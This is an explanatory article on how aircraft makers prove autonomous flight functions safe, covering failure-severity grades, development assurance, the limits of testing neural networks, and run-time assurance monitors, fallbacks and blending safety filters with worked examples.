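# Architectures for combining autonomous functions and human supervisors in aircraft, and how each affects proof of safety

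## What must be shown before an aircraft function is approved

An autonomous function in an aircraft is software that selects and carries out a decision or action in flight without waiting for a person to choose it. It may steer away from other traffic, land the aircraft or pick a new route around a storm. A conventional autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote out in full. Many newer functions use machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules, or planning software that searches through more possibilities than anyone could list. Before such an aircraft may carry passengers, its maker has to satisfy a regulator that the function is safe enough. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both use methods of proof developed for conventional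 software, and people in the field disagree about what evidence should be required where those methods are not enough.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists visual landing among the concrete uses of computer vision in aircraft, and EASA has studied a visual landing guidance system with the company Daedalean. In a hypothetical system of this kind, a camera in the nose films the approach. A neural network (a model made of many simple calculating units whose settings come from training) finds the runway in each image and estimates how far the aircraft has strayed from the correct path. Flight software turns the estimate into steering commands. At a set height, the software either continues to touchdown or goes around, which means it breaks off the landing and climbs away to try again. Because the software makes that choice and acts on it, the whole chain from camera to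 steering is an autonomous function.

A designer can add a monitor, a fallback and a human supervisor around the network. The monitor checks the autonomous function, or the aircraft's state, against stated limits during flight. For example, it might compare the network's estimate with a position from satellite navigation and reject the estimate when the two differ too much. The fallback, perhaps a conventional autopilot that flies the go-around, then takes over. The supervisor oversees the landing from on board or from the ground, and may authorise, veto or replace what the software does. Engineers call a component assured when they have enough evidence, by accepted methods, that it does what its safety role requires. A conventional autopilot can reach that standard, but the network is hard to assure.

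### Grading the failures

In a safety assessment, engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft and its occupants if a function stopped working or misbehaved. They call each such outcome a failure condition. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American guidance for large aeroplanes, defines five grades of severity and sets a permitted frequency for all but the mildest. The last column of the table gives the development assurance level (DAL) for each grade, which is how rigorously developers must work, from A (the most rigorous) down to E.

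| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people; a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
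| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E |

The grade depends on the circumstances as well as the fault. If the network places the runway thirty metres too far left when the aircraft is at a thousand feet on a clear day, with a pilot watching, the error may give the pilot a little extra work. At fifty feet in fog, the same error could put the aircraft into the ground beside the runway, which makes the failure condition catastrophic. The maker of an aircraft built to land in fog cannot argue that fog is rare, because the FAA usually wants the assessment to assume a probability of 1 for weather the aircraft is designed to handle.

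The figure of one in a billion comes from an overall limit, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that limit, or one in a billion hours. The hundred is an assumption, so the target is best read as a share of the overall limit. The FAA treats its numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and it accepts a calculated result up to about three times the figure because data on component failures are seldom precise. Its verbal standard is that a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of that type.

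A second requirement, at least as important for autonomous functions, is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Under the FAA's definition, a single failure includes any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent. If the landing monitor uses the same camera as the network, one smear of de-icing fluid on the lens can cause errors in both, and the assessment has to count the two failures as one. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables two components assumed to be independent in the safety argument. The FAA asks for special attention to events that could disable both a system and its safeguard.

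The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. Instead, the maker has to verify that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time, without an excessive workload. If the maker can verify this, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the corrective action; otherwise, the maker has to change the task or the system. The analysis therefore gives a supervisor's action either full credit or none, so it is very important that the judgement about the supervisor is right.

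### From severity to development assurance

Hardware parts break at rates that engineers can measure and combine into a probability of failure for the whole system. Software does not wear out. Its faults are mistakes in the requirements, design or code, and they cause failures whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. EASA notes that safety assessments therefore do not quantify software reliability. The calculation usually covers only the computer that runs the software and the inputs the software receives.

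Development assurance is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a system. The level of confidence required depends on the harm those errors could cause. A neural network that only suggests efficient cruising altitudes to a pilot, such as Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, is at development assurance level (DAL) D. A camera function that lands an aircraft in fog would start at DAL A, the strictest level.

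Most of this work follows three industry standards. ARP4754B, from the engineering body SAE International, describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, including how to capture requirements and assign a DAL to every function and item. The DAL can sometimes be lowered where the architecture provides independent protection. ARP4761A, also from SAE, gives the methods for assessing safety, including the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure condition to the combinations of faults that could cause it. DO-178C, from the American standards organisation RTCA, lists the objectives that developers of airborne software must meet at each level.

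Regulators use a DAL in place of a measured failure rate. Nobody has observed that DAL A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept the process because it suits software that people can specify, read and check, and because measuring such a low failure rate directly is impractical.

### How far testing can go

The arithmetic behind that last point is short. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test has to be so long that a function with rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it cleanly:

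e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a function fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need some 340,000 years, and a thousand would need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to roughly 4.7 billion hours. Strictly, any change to the software restarts the count. The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble future flights, with the same mixture of glare, rain and worn runway paint.

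Testing becomes practical further down the severity scale. Showing that a major failure condition occurs no more than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of flying without one, which a hundred aircraft each flying ten hours a day would log in ten months. A hazardous condition would still take 30 million hours, which is beyond any normal test programme.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center showed that classical statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing when applied to life-critical software. They also concluded that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, do not remove the need for this testing.

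A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours of flight in about four months. But the result would hold only for simulated runways seen by a simulated camera. Simulation therefore replaces the problem of flying billions of hours with the problem of showing that the simulator is accurate enough for the network to make its mistakes on the same images in the real world.

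### Where tracing from requirements to code breaks down

DO-178C compensates for the shortage of test hours by requiring developers to write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the code back to a requirement, and test each requirement. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability and testing as the foundation of certification for aviation software.

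Another check, structural coverage, measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At DAL C the tests must run every statement. At DAL B they must also take every decision both ways, and at DAL A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change its outcome by itself. If no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the software can do something that nobody asked for.

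Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have to get such products approved. Their paper, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explains why these checks are inadequate for a neural network. A developer can write a requirement that the function find the runway, but not one that describes what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle, so the training images have to convey that. The requirements also cannot be linked to the implementation, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and no single weight means anything to a human reader. Coverage is no longer a useful warning, because every unit in the network takes part to some degree in every calculation, so one test image can yield 100% coverage.

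The program that runs the network may well pass every check in DO-178C, because an engineer can trace each line to a requirement for simple multiplication and addition. But the behavior that could crash the aircraft depends on the network's weights, which this tracing does not cover.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs produce consistent responses. But the developer has no way to know which inputs will produce wrong responses. One such input might be a wet runway at dusk with a straight, well-lit road beside it.

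Machine learning is the clearest case, but other complex software has a milder version of the problem. Every line of a hand-written route planner may trace to a requirement such as "find the cheapest route that keeps clear of traffic and terrain", but that tells an assessor little about what the planner will do with forty aircraft and a closed airport. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex or integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

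For learned functions, EASA proposes to add learning assurance, evidence about data, training and testing meant to show that the function performs as intended. The evidence applies within an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the function is designed to work. Until there is more experience with these methods, the agency's 2024 guidance rules out learned components at DAL A or B, including the fog-landing network.

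### How much authority the person keeps

Regulators classify a learned function by severity and by how authority is divided between the software and the person using it. EASA distinguishes six levels of this division, and the last column below shows how they apply to the camera landing.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person | Camera landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
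| 1B | Supports decisions | Full | Recommends landing or going around |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the person's direction | Full | Lands or goes around; the pilot can check and overrule each decision |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Shares the approach with the pilot and takes some decisions itself |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | Lands by itself; a remote operator can step in after an alert |
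| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Lands with nobody overseeing it |

At Level 1 a person makes every decision, so autonomous functions begin at Level 2. The main change comes at Level 3A. Up to Level 2B, the person must be able to intervene in every decision or action, but at 3A the person intervenes only when safety requires it. EASA's example of 3A is an operator who monitors a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. A system's level is based on the most it can do and does not change. If the level is in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher one.

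The 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed update that also explores Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described a Level 0 for systems that process information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. The levels record who has authority but do not establish that the person can use it in the seconds before touchdown, and EASA warns in the conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

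A maker who wants to land passengers by camera in fog therefore needs evidence that neither flight hours nor tracing can provide, and there are four main positions on where to find it. The first is to bound the function with an assured monitor and fallback that keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, so that the network itself need not be proven. The second is to prove the function itself before flight, through mathematical verification or evidence about its data and training. The third, more cautious position is to separate the function from everything flight-critical, so that even its worst failure has only a small effect. The fourth is to rely on a human supervisor who can notice the error and take over in time.

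## Bounding an unproven function with a monitor and a fallback

Run-time assurance means using an assured monitor and fallback to bound an unassured function in flight. For the fog landing, the maker must prove that the monitor will detect trouble while there is still room to escape, and that the fallback will then fly the aircraft to safety.

Such a proof is attractive mainly because it can cover everything the network might do. The designer assumes that the network may output any steering command at any moment and shows that the aircraft still stays within its limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, conclude that verifying safety gets no harder as the function grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when they change the function. A developer could retrain the camera network on images of snow-covered runways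 and install the new version without changing the safety argument. Under a testing approach, the developer would have to start the three billion flight hours again after the same change.

DO-178C suits the parts that do need full assurance. An engineer can write down exactly when the monitor must reject a position estimate, trace that requirement to a few lines of code and test it. Engineers cannot trace requirements this way in a learned component, so Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends placing such components inside a run-time assurance architecture.

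### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes his Simplex architecture, which switches between a simple controller that engineers can verify and a complex one that performs better. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

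*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a much faster one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified layer, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. A simple test then checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs past a time limit, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct however bad the fast program is.

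Flight control lacks such an easy check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking where the command would lead and allowing it, whether or not it is correct, if the simple controller could still recover the aircraft from the resulting state. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example from airline service. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. By this principle, the 777 should stay within the conditions in which the older laws can keep it stable.

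Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the idea's later development in *ASTM F3269*. A 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the idea run-time assurance. In 2015, Schierman and colleagues extended it to several layers of control, from stabilising one aircraft to planning a fleet's missions, and considered several fallbacks in one system.

NASA's contribution was to run several monitors side by side. Between 2015 and 2017, engineers who had worked on automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighters built the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a system for small drones that handled airspace boundaries and forced landings as well as ground-collision avoidance. According to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, the FAA took a strong interest, and the standards organisation ASTM International formed a working group to capture the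 concept.

The group produced ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), numbered F3269. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for drones but allows for use on aircraft with people aboard. It also lets the monitor check the function's output directly, whereas the first edition was written for monitors that track the aircraft's state, and it adds rules for using several monitors. It was still ASTM's active edition in June 2026. Shield AI (2025) is developing a multi-monitor system to the 2021 standard for its Hivemind autonomy software, together with a firm led by Mark Skoog, who ran the NASA work.

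### The components and what each must do

The ASTM architecture surrounds the autonomous function with assured components: an input manager, a monitor, a switch and at least one fallback. A safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop them. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the autonomous function's job calls for DAL A, every component that bounds it must also be developed to DAL A. In the fog landing, the maker therefore still has to do DAL A work, but on parts simple enough to make it feasible.

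The **input manager** turns raw data into data that the monitor and fallback can rely on. It rejects values that make no sense, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and then uses known models of behaviour to compare independent measurements. If the altimeter reading drops fifty metres in a tenth of a second while the vertical speed sensor shows a gentle descent, at least one of them is wrong. The input manager must also report the quality of the data it passes on, including its accuracy and delay. When the monitor examines the network's output directly, the input manager first runs the same checks on that output so that malformed data cannot corrupt the monitor.

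ASTM requires the monitor to detect behaviour indicating that the aircraft *will* leave a safe state. The designer therefore sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and doing so counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. When the aircraft crosses the inner limit, the monitor selects a fallback. The fallback may bring the aircraft back inside that limit and return control to the autonomous function, or it may hold the aircraft between the two limits for as long as necessary, which ASTM still counts as safe operation.

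The switch connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at any time, and only the monitor controls it. The designer must ensure that changing sources does not jolt the aircraft dangerously. The switch is the simplest part, but if it jams on the network's output, the monitor and fallback are useless. The maker cannot claim credit for an unassured network working correctly while the switch is jammed, so for a catastrophic failure condition the design must tolerate a jammed switch. ASTM therefore requires the designer to detect and handle failures of the assured components themselves.

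ASTM calls the fallback the recovery function. It may use only assured data, its commands must be ready when it is selected, and it must keep the aircraft within the outer limit. It can perform worse than the autonomous function in every other respect. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot with an assured fallback, backed up by a pilot who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. They also describe a German cargo drone whose fallback ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, which protects people on the ground but sacrifices the drone.

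The designer must also establish where the protection works. For each fallback, this means finding the operating points (combinations of speed, height and other conditions) at which analysis before flight can show that the fallback keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor, it means finding the points at which it can detect misbehaviour. With F for these fallback regions and M for the monitor regions, the covered region is

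D = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

At least one fallback and at least one monitor must work at every covered point, and the operator may use the system only at those points. If the landing monitor depends on satellite navigation, an airport in a deep valley with poor reception falls outside the covered region. The maker then has to add another kind of monitor or rule out landings at that airport.

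Read literally, the formula would also be satisfied at a point where the only working monitor detects terrain and the only working fallback avoids traffic, so a careful designer applies it to one hazard at a time. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more strictly, requiring a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* fallback at each point.

### When monitors demand different actions

An aircraft may be near the ground, other traffic, a storm and a no-fly zone all at once. NASA gave each hazard its own small monitor, much as a pilot checks the terrain and then the traffic. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Skoog explains that NASA decided against a single algorithm for every hazard because it would become so complex that it would be as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to bound.

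Separate monitors can request incompatible maneuvers. The traffic monitor may request a right turn while the terrain monitor requests a left turn away from a hillside. In EVAA, each monitor calculates a figure for the consequence of not getting control, and a component that NASA named the moral compass gives control to the monitor with the highest figure. For example, the terrain monitor gets control if the alternative is losing the aircraft and the airspace monitor is only preventing the aircraft from crossing the corner of a no-fly zone.

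The weights come from a separate set of "rules of behavior", which a regulator or another authority can define and which may differ between a desert and a city. The selection is deterministic, so an assessor can work out in advance what the system will do in a given conflict. NASA began flight tests in May 2017 near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, where the system had to resolve conflicts between following a route, respecting an airspace boundary and avoiding the ground. The project later moved from flight tests to linked simulators because of the Covid-19 lockdown, according to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021).

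ASTM adopted the general scheme without NASA's particular method. An arbitrator inside the monitor must evaluate the competing recommendations and select exactly one, and the designer must have a rule for ranking the fallbacks. ASTM suggests choosing the fallback with the lowest-risk outcome. In its 2017 text, ASTM also advised designers to consider how long each fallback takes to work.

Priority rules weaken the safety proof because the designer calculates each monitor's threshold on the assumption that its fallback will start as soon as the threshold is crossed. If a higher-priority monitor has control at that moment, the assumption is false and the lower-priority monitor's limit may be broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must first climb away from the ground and crosses an airspace boundary as a result. This may be acceptable, but the safety case can no longer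 include the claim that the aircraft will not cross the boundary.

The alternative is an integrated system that looks for one manoeuvre satisfying all the limits, for example by considering only escapes from traffic that also clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues judge that this produces better manoeuvres but greatly increases cost and development time. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but more of the safety proof then depends on the arbitrator. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration among the problems that need further research.

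### Where the fallback has to take over

A monitor must trigger the fallback before the aircraft reaches a limit, because by then it is too late to avoid exceeding it. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no driver could prevent the crash. They distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from the smaller set of states from which the vehicle can continue to satisfy it. The edge of the smaller set is the switching boundary, where the fallback must take over to keep the aircraft safe.

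The boundary is easy to derive for an aircraft that must not descend below a fixed altitude, the floor. Let v be its sink rate, τ the total delay before the fallback starts to change the flight path, a the upward acceleration the fallback then produces, and ε the largest error in measured altitude.

During the delay, the aircraft keeps sinking at v and loses vτ of height. The pull-up then takes v/a seconds to bring the sink rate to zero. The average sink rate over that time is v/2, so the aircraft loses a further v²/(2a). Since the altimeter may read too high by as much as ε, the designer has to add that as well. The fallback must start no later than when the measured height above the floor falls to

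h = vτ + v²/(2a) + ε

If an aircraft sinks at 7 m/s, the delay is 1 s and the pull-up gives an upward acceleration of 2.94 m/s² (0.3 g), the aircraft loses 7 m during the delay and 8.3 m in the pull-up. With another 10 m for altimeter error, the fallback must start about 25 m above the floor. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Height above the floor at which the fallback must start |
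|---|---|
| Original example | 25.3 m |
| Sink rate of 14 m/s | 57.3 m |
| Delay of 2 s | 32.3 m |
| Pull-up half as strong | 33.7 m |
| Altitude error of 2 m | 17.3 m |
| Autonomous function pushes the nose down during the delay, adding 2.94 m/s² of downward acceleration | 35.3 m |

Sink rate has the largest effect in the table because the height lost in the pull-up grows with its square. The simple formula assumes a steady descent during the one-second delay, but the autonomous function may still be flying the aircraft for part of that time, and the safety argument has to hold whatever it commands. In the last row, the sink rate reaches 9.94 m/s before the pull-up begins. A designer who wants a guarantee has to either calculate with the worst command the function can give or limit how hard it can push the nose down.

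The delay also has several parts. In the 2017 edition of its standard, ASTM counted the time to sense and process the inputs, the time for the monitor and switch to act, and the time for the fallback to begin manoeuvring. If a person is involved in the recovery, their response time has to be included too. At 7 m/s, the aircraft travels seven metres further for each additional second of delay.

Given this boundary, no sequence of commands from the autonomous function can take the aircraft through the floor. At every check, the monitor predicts where the requested command would put the aircraft by the next check. The command goes through if the aircraft would still be on the safe side of the boundary; otherwise, the fallback takes over. The aircraft starts on the safe side, every command that passes leaves it there, and the fallback can stop the descent above the floor from every state on that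 side.

Once the descent has stopped, the aircraft still needs somewhere safe to remain. A helicopter may be able to hover, while an aeroplane can fly a holding circle clear of terrain. Hobbs and colleagues treat a safe state of this kind as the end point of the fallback's manoeuvre. If the whole path to that state is safe and the aircraft can stay in it, a prediction covering a short time is enough to show safety afterwards.

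For a single altitude floor, engineers can calculate the boundary before flight and store it as a formula. Mountainous terrain and a turning aircraft involve too many variables for a stored formula, so the monitor can instead simulate the fallback's manoeuvre repeatedly during flight and switch to the fallback when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. This handles changing surroundings better, but it takes more computing power on board, and the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

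### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that if certain assumptions hold, no output of the autonomous function can push the aircraft past the stated limits, even though the function is a network nobody can inspect. But the assumptions are about the aircraft or its surroundings, and the maker has to support each one with separate evidence.

The aircraft must behave as the model predicts. Suppose ice on the wings halves the pull-up in the altitude example. A fallback that starts at 25.3 m, with the altimeter reading 10 m too high, then lets the aircraft sink about 8 m below the floor. Every component has worked as designed, but the designer's value for a was too high. Hobbs and colleagues recommend modelling a range of possible behaviour where the model and aircraft could differ significantly. The designer then uses the weakest credible pull-up, which moves the boundary higher.

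The sensor figures must also be true limits. Manufacturers often quote an error bound that holds only 95% of the time. If the 10 m in the example were such a figure, about one reading in twenty would be off by more than 10 m, which is far too many to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Comparing several sensors helps only if no common-cause failure can make them all wrong.

The assumption that the limits are complete is perhaps the hardest to check, because no calculation reveals a missing limit. An altitude floor gives no protection against a radio mast that rises above it, or during landing, when the aircraft has to descend below it. For landing, the monitor needs limits on height, sideways position, speed and sink rate that narrow towards the runway. A network that places the runway thirty metres too far left could still fly a smooth approach, and only a monitor with an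 independent measurement of sideways position could detect the error.

Finally, the fallback has to work when the monitor selects it. Sha requires three properties. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designer has assumed possible. A network that takes so much computing time that the monitor misses its deadline would defeat the architecture even if it never issued a dangerous command. Even a fallback that works as designed may not leave the aircraft safe, for example if it flies a go-around with little fuel.

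How reliable the monitor and fallback must be also depends on how often the network needs rescuing. Suppose it needs rescuing once in 1,000 flight hours. To keep catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours, the monitor and fallback together may fail in at most one rescue in a million. If the network needs rescuing every hour, the limit is one in a billion. A modest amount of ordinary testing is therefore useful, because about 3,000 hours without a rescue would support the rate of one in 1,000 hours with 95% confidence.

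It holds only if the conditions that cause the network to make errors do not also make recovery more likely to fail, and experiments have to show how often monitors catch errors in practice. ASTM warns designers against using run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the autonomous function, and the first edition of its standard treated repeated use of the fallback as a possible sign that the function was performing badly.

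### Early switching and needless interventions

A designer can allow for doubts about any of these assumptions by making the fallback start earlier, but it will then sometimes take over when nothing is wrong. In the altitude example, the aircraft needs 15.3 m to stop its descent. The fallback starts 10 m higher than necessary when the altimeter is correct, and 20 m higher when the altimeter reads 10 m too low. A drone inspecting a pipeline just above its altitude floor might be repeatedly pulled away from a safe flight path.

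Needless interventions can reduce safety. Each unnecessary go-around in fog sends the aircraft back into traffic for another approach. People also stop trusting a system that interrupts them for no reason. During the development of automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighters, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. ASTM does not require a particular false-alarm rate, but it recommends that the designer set an acceptable rate in the specification and choose the threshold to meet it.

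Better information relaxes the trade-off. Reducing the altitude error from 10 m to 2 m lets the aircraft fly 8 m lower with the same protection. A boundary that changes with the sink rate also helps. At 2 m/s the formula gives 12.7 m, so a monitor with a fixed threshold of 25.3 m would interrupt a gentle descent at twice the necessary height. ASTM permits variable limits but notes that they may be imprecise and may need their own margin.

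The designer must also decide when to return control to the unproven function. If the monitor does so as soon as the aircraft is back on the safe side of the boundary, a faulty function may push it straight back, and control will switch rapidly between the function and the fallback. This chattering can wear out the actuators that move the control surfaces and give passengers a rough ride. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching a set height or a supervisor approving the return. This prevents chattering but prolongs the interruption caused by every false alarm. A safety filter, which continuously adjusts commands towards safe ones, avoids the abrupt change of control but needs more computation and a more complex design.

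## Correcting commands continuously instead of switching

Developers of safety filters object that an abrupt switch takes more authority from the pilot or autonomous function than safety requires. For example, a survey aircraft drifting slowly towards a restricted area might need only a slight change of heading, but a switching system waits until the aircraft reaches the switching boundary and then flies the whole escape manoeuvre, which ends the survey. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such interventions are too restrictive for aircraft that have to manoeuvre close to their limits. The filter it presents, Guardrails, mixes the incoming commands with those of the fallback, and increases the fallback's share as the aircraft runs out of room.

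The maker still needs a fallback and a way to measure the remaining safety margin, both of them assured. Blended commands do not fit ASTM's switch, which selects a single source, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the second edition of the standard could allow filters.

### The states from which the aircraft can recover

A set of states is *forward invariant* under a controller if an aircraft that starts in the set stays in it for as long as that controller is flying. A state here includes position, speed, attitude and heading. The permitted side of a geofence (a software-defined boundary that the aircraft must not cross) is usually not forward invariant under any controller, because an aircraft can be on that side but already too close to the boundary to turn away.

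Guardrails therefore starts from a small set of states that the designer can check, the *backup safe set*, which is forward invariant under the fallback. ("Backup" is the filter literature's word for the fallback.) In Singletary and colleagues' tests on an F-16 fighter, the fallback is a level 180-degree turn in the shorter direction, and the backup safe set consists of states in which the aircraft has completed the turn. The larger *implicit safe set* contains every state from which the fallback would bring the aircraft into the backup safe set within a fixed time, without breaking a limit on the way. During flight, the computer simulates the turn to test whether the current state belongs to this larger set.

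*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) simulates an aircraft that flies at 200 m/s and turns at 45 degrees of bank. The radius of such a turn is v²/(g tan φ), or about 4.1 km, so an aircraft heading straight for a geofence gets 4.1 km closer before it is flying parallel to it. At 3 km from the fence, that aircraft is in permitted airspace but outside the implicit safe set, while one flying parallel to the fence at the same distance is inside the set because it can turn away. A fallback turn at 60 degrees of bank would have a radius of only 2.4 km, so the size of the implicit safe set depends on the chosen manoeuvre.

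In symbols, let x be the current state, x_t the predicted state after t seconds of the fallback, and T the length of the prediction. Let c(x) be the margin to the nearest limit, which is negative once the aircraft has broken one. Let b(x) be a similar measure that is zero or more inside the backup safe set. Then

h(x) = min{ c(x_t) for every t from 0 to T, b(x_T) }

and the implicit safe set S contains all states with h(x) ≥ 0. S is forward invariant under the fallback: if x is in S, then x_t is in S for all t ≥ 0. If the recovery works from the current state, it also works from every later point on the same path.

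The value h is the smallest margin anywhere along the predicted recovery, which can be much less than the current distance to the limit. If a diving aircraft is 1,000 ft above its minimum altitude and would lose 900 ft while recovering, h is 100 ft. The computer can check only a finite number of instants along the path, so the aircraft might break a limit between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with smaller time steps or slightly tighter limits.

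### The blending law

Guardrails calculates the command it sends to the aircraft as

k = (1 − λ)k_desired + λk_backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

Here k_desired is the command from the pilot or autonomous function, k_backup is the fallback's command and λ is the fallback's share. The designer chooses β, which sets how sharply that share rises near the boundary.

Suppose h is in feet and β is 0.01 per foot. The pilot requests a load factor of 0.5 g to push the nose down, while the fallback requests 1.5 g to pull up. Load factor is the force the pilot feels as a multiple of normal weight, and about 1 g keeps an aircraft in level flight.

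| Margin h | Fallback's share λ | Load factor sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 0.00005 | 0.50 g |
| 300 ft | 0.05 | 0.55 g |
| 69 ft | 0.50 | 1.00 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 1.50 g |

At the boundary the exponent is zero, so λ is 1, the pilot's term disappears and the aircraft receives only the fallback's command. The safety proof depends on this. Because h changes continuously, the aircraft cannot leave S without passing through h = 0, where the fallback keeps it in S. If a gust or modelling error pushes h below zero, the "max" in the formula holds λ at 1, but the proof no longer applies.

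Doubling β halves the distances in the table, so the fallback would have half the authority at 35 ft instead of 69 ft. With a very large β, the filter behaves almost like a switch. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) found in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* that no single value suits every speed. A fast drone needs to start braking early, but the same setting keeps a slow one too far from the fence. They solved this by dividing h by the speed towards the fence. They also had the fallback move the drone away from the fence, because if it only stopped the drone there, λ would stay at 1 and the pilot could not fly away.

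In one test, a pilot flew a drone toward a geofence at 104 km/h and kept commanding it forward. The drone began to brake 15 m from the fence and stopped 1.7 m short of it. In another test, the pilot sent no commands while the drone fell from 70 m, and the filter stopped it 1.8 m above the ground. Each calculation took about 350 microseconds on a 10-gram microcontroller, so the method does not need a powerful computer.

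Blending works best when a command halfway between the two is also useful, as it is for roll rate or load factor. It works poorly when one command would turn the aircraft left of a storm and the other right, because their average is straight ahead, toward the storm. The safety proof still holds, since the fallback takes over fully at the boundary, but the aircraft wastes maneuvering room on the way there. In the fog landing, averaging the landing and go-around commands might leave the aircraft flying level above the runway, so at some point the system has to commit to landing or going around.

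### Filters that solve an optimisation problem

Most filters of this family look for the smallest sufficient correction instead of mixing two commands. They limit how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α(h) limits how fast the margin h may shrink, and it rises from zero at the boundary as the margin grows. If α(h) is 0.1h per second, the aircraft may lose margin at up to 100 ft/s when it has 1,000 ft left, at up to 10 ft/s when it has 100 ft left, and not at all at the boundary. A *control barrier function* is a margin h for which some available command always meets this limit. At each step, the computer solves a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the command closest to the pilot's that meets the limit. If the pilot's command already meets it, the computer passes it on unchanged.

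Such a filter restricts only the part of a command that reduces the safety margin, so an aircraft can still fly fast along a geofence, whereas a blend dilutes the whole command, including the harmless part. Singletary, Swann and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and expect it to matter for collision avoidance between racing drones.

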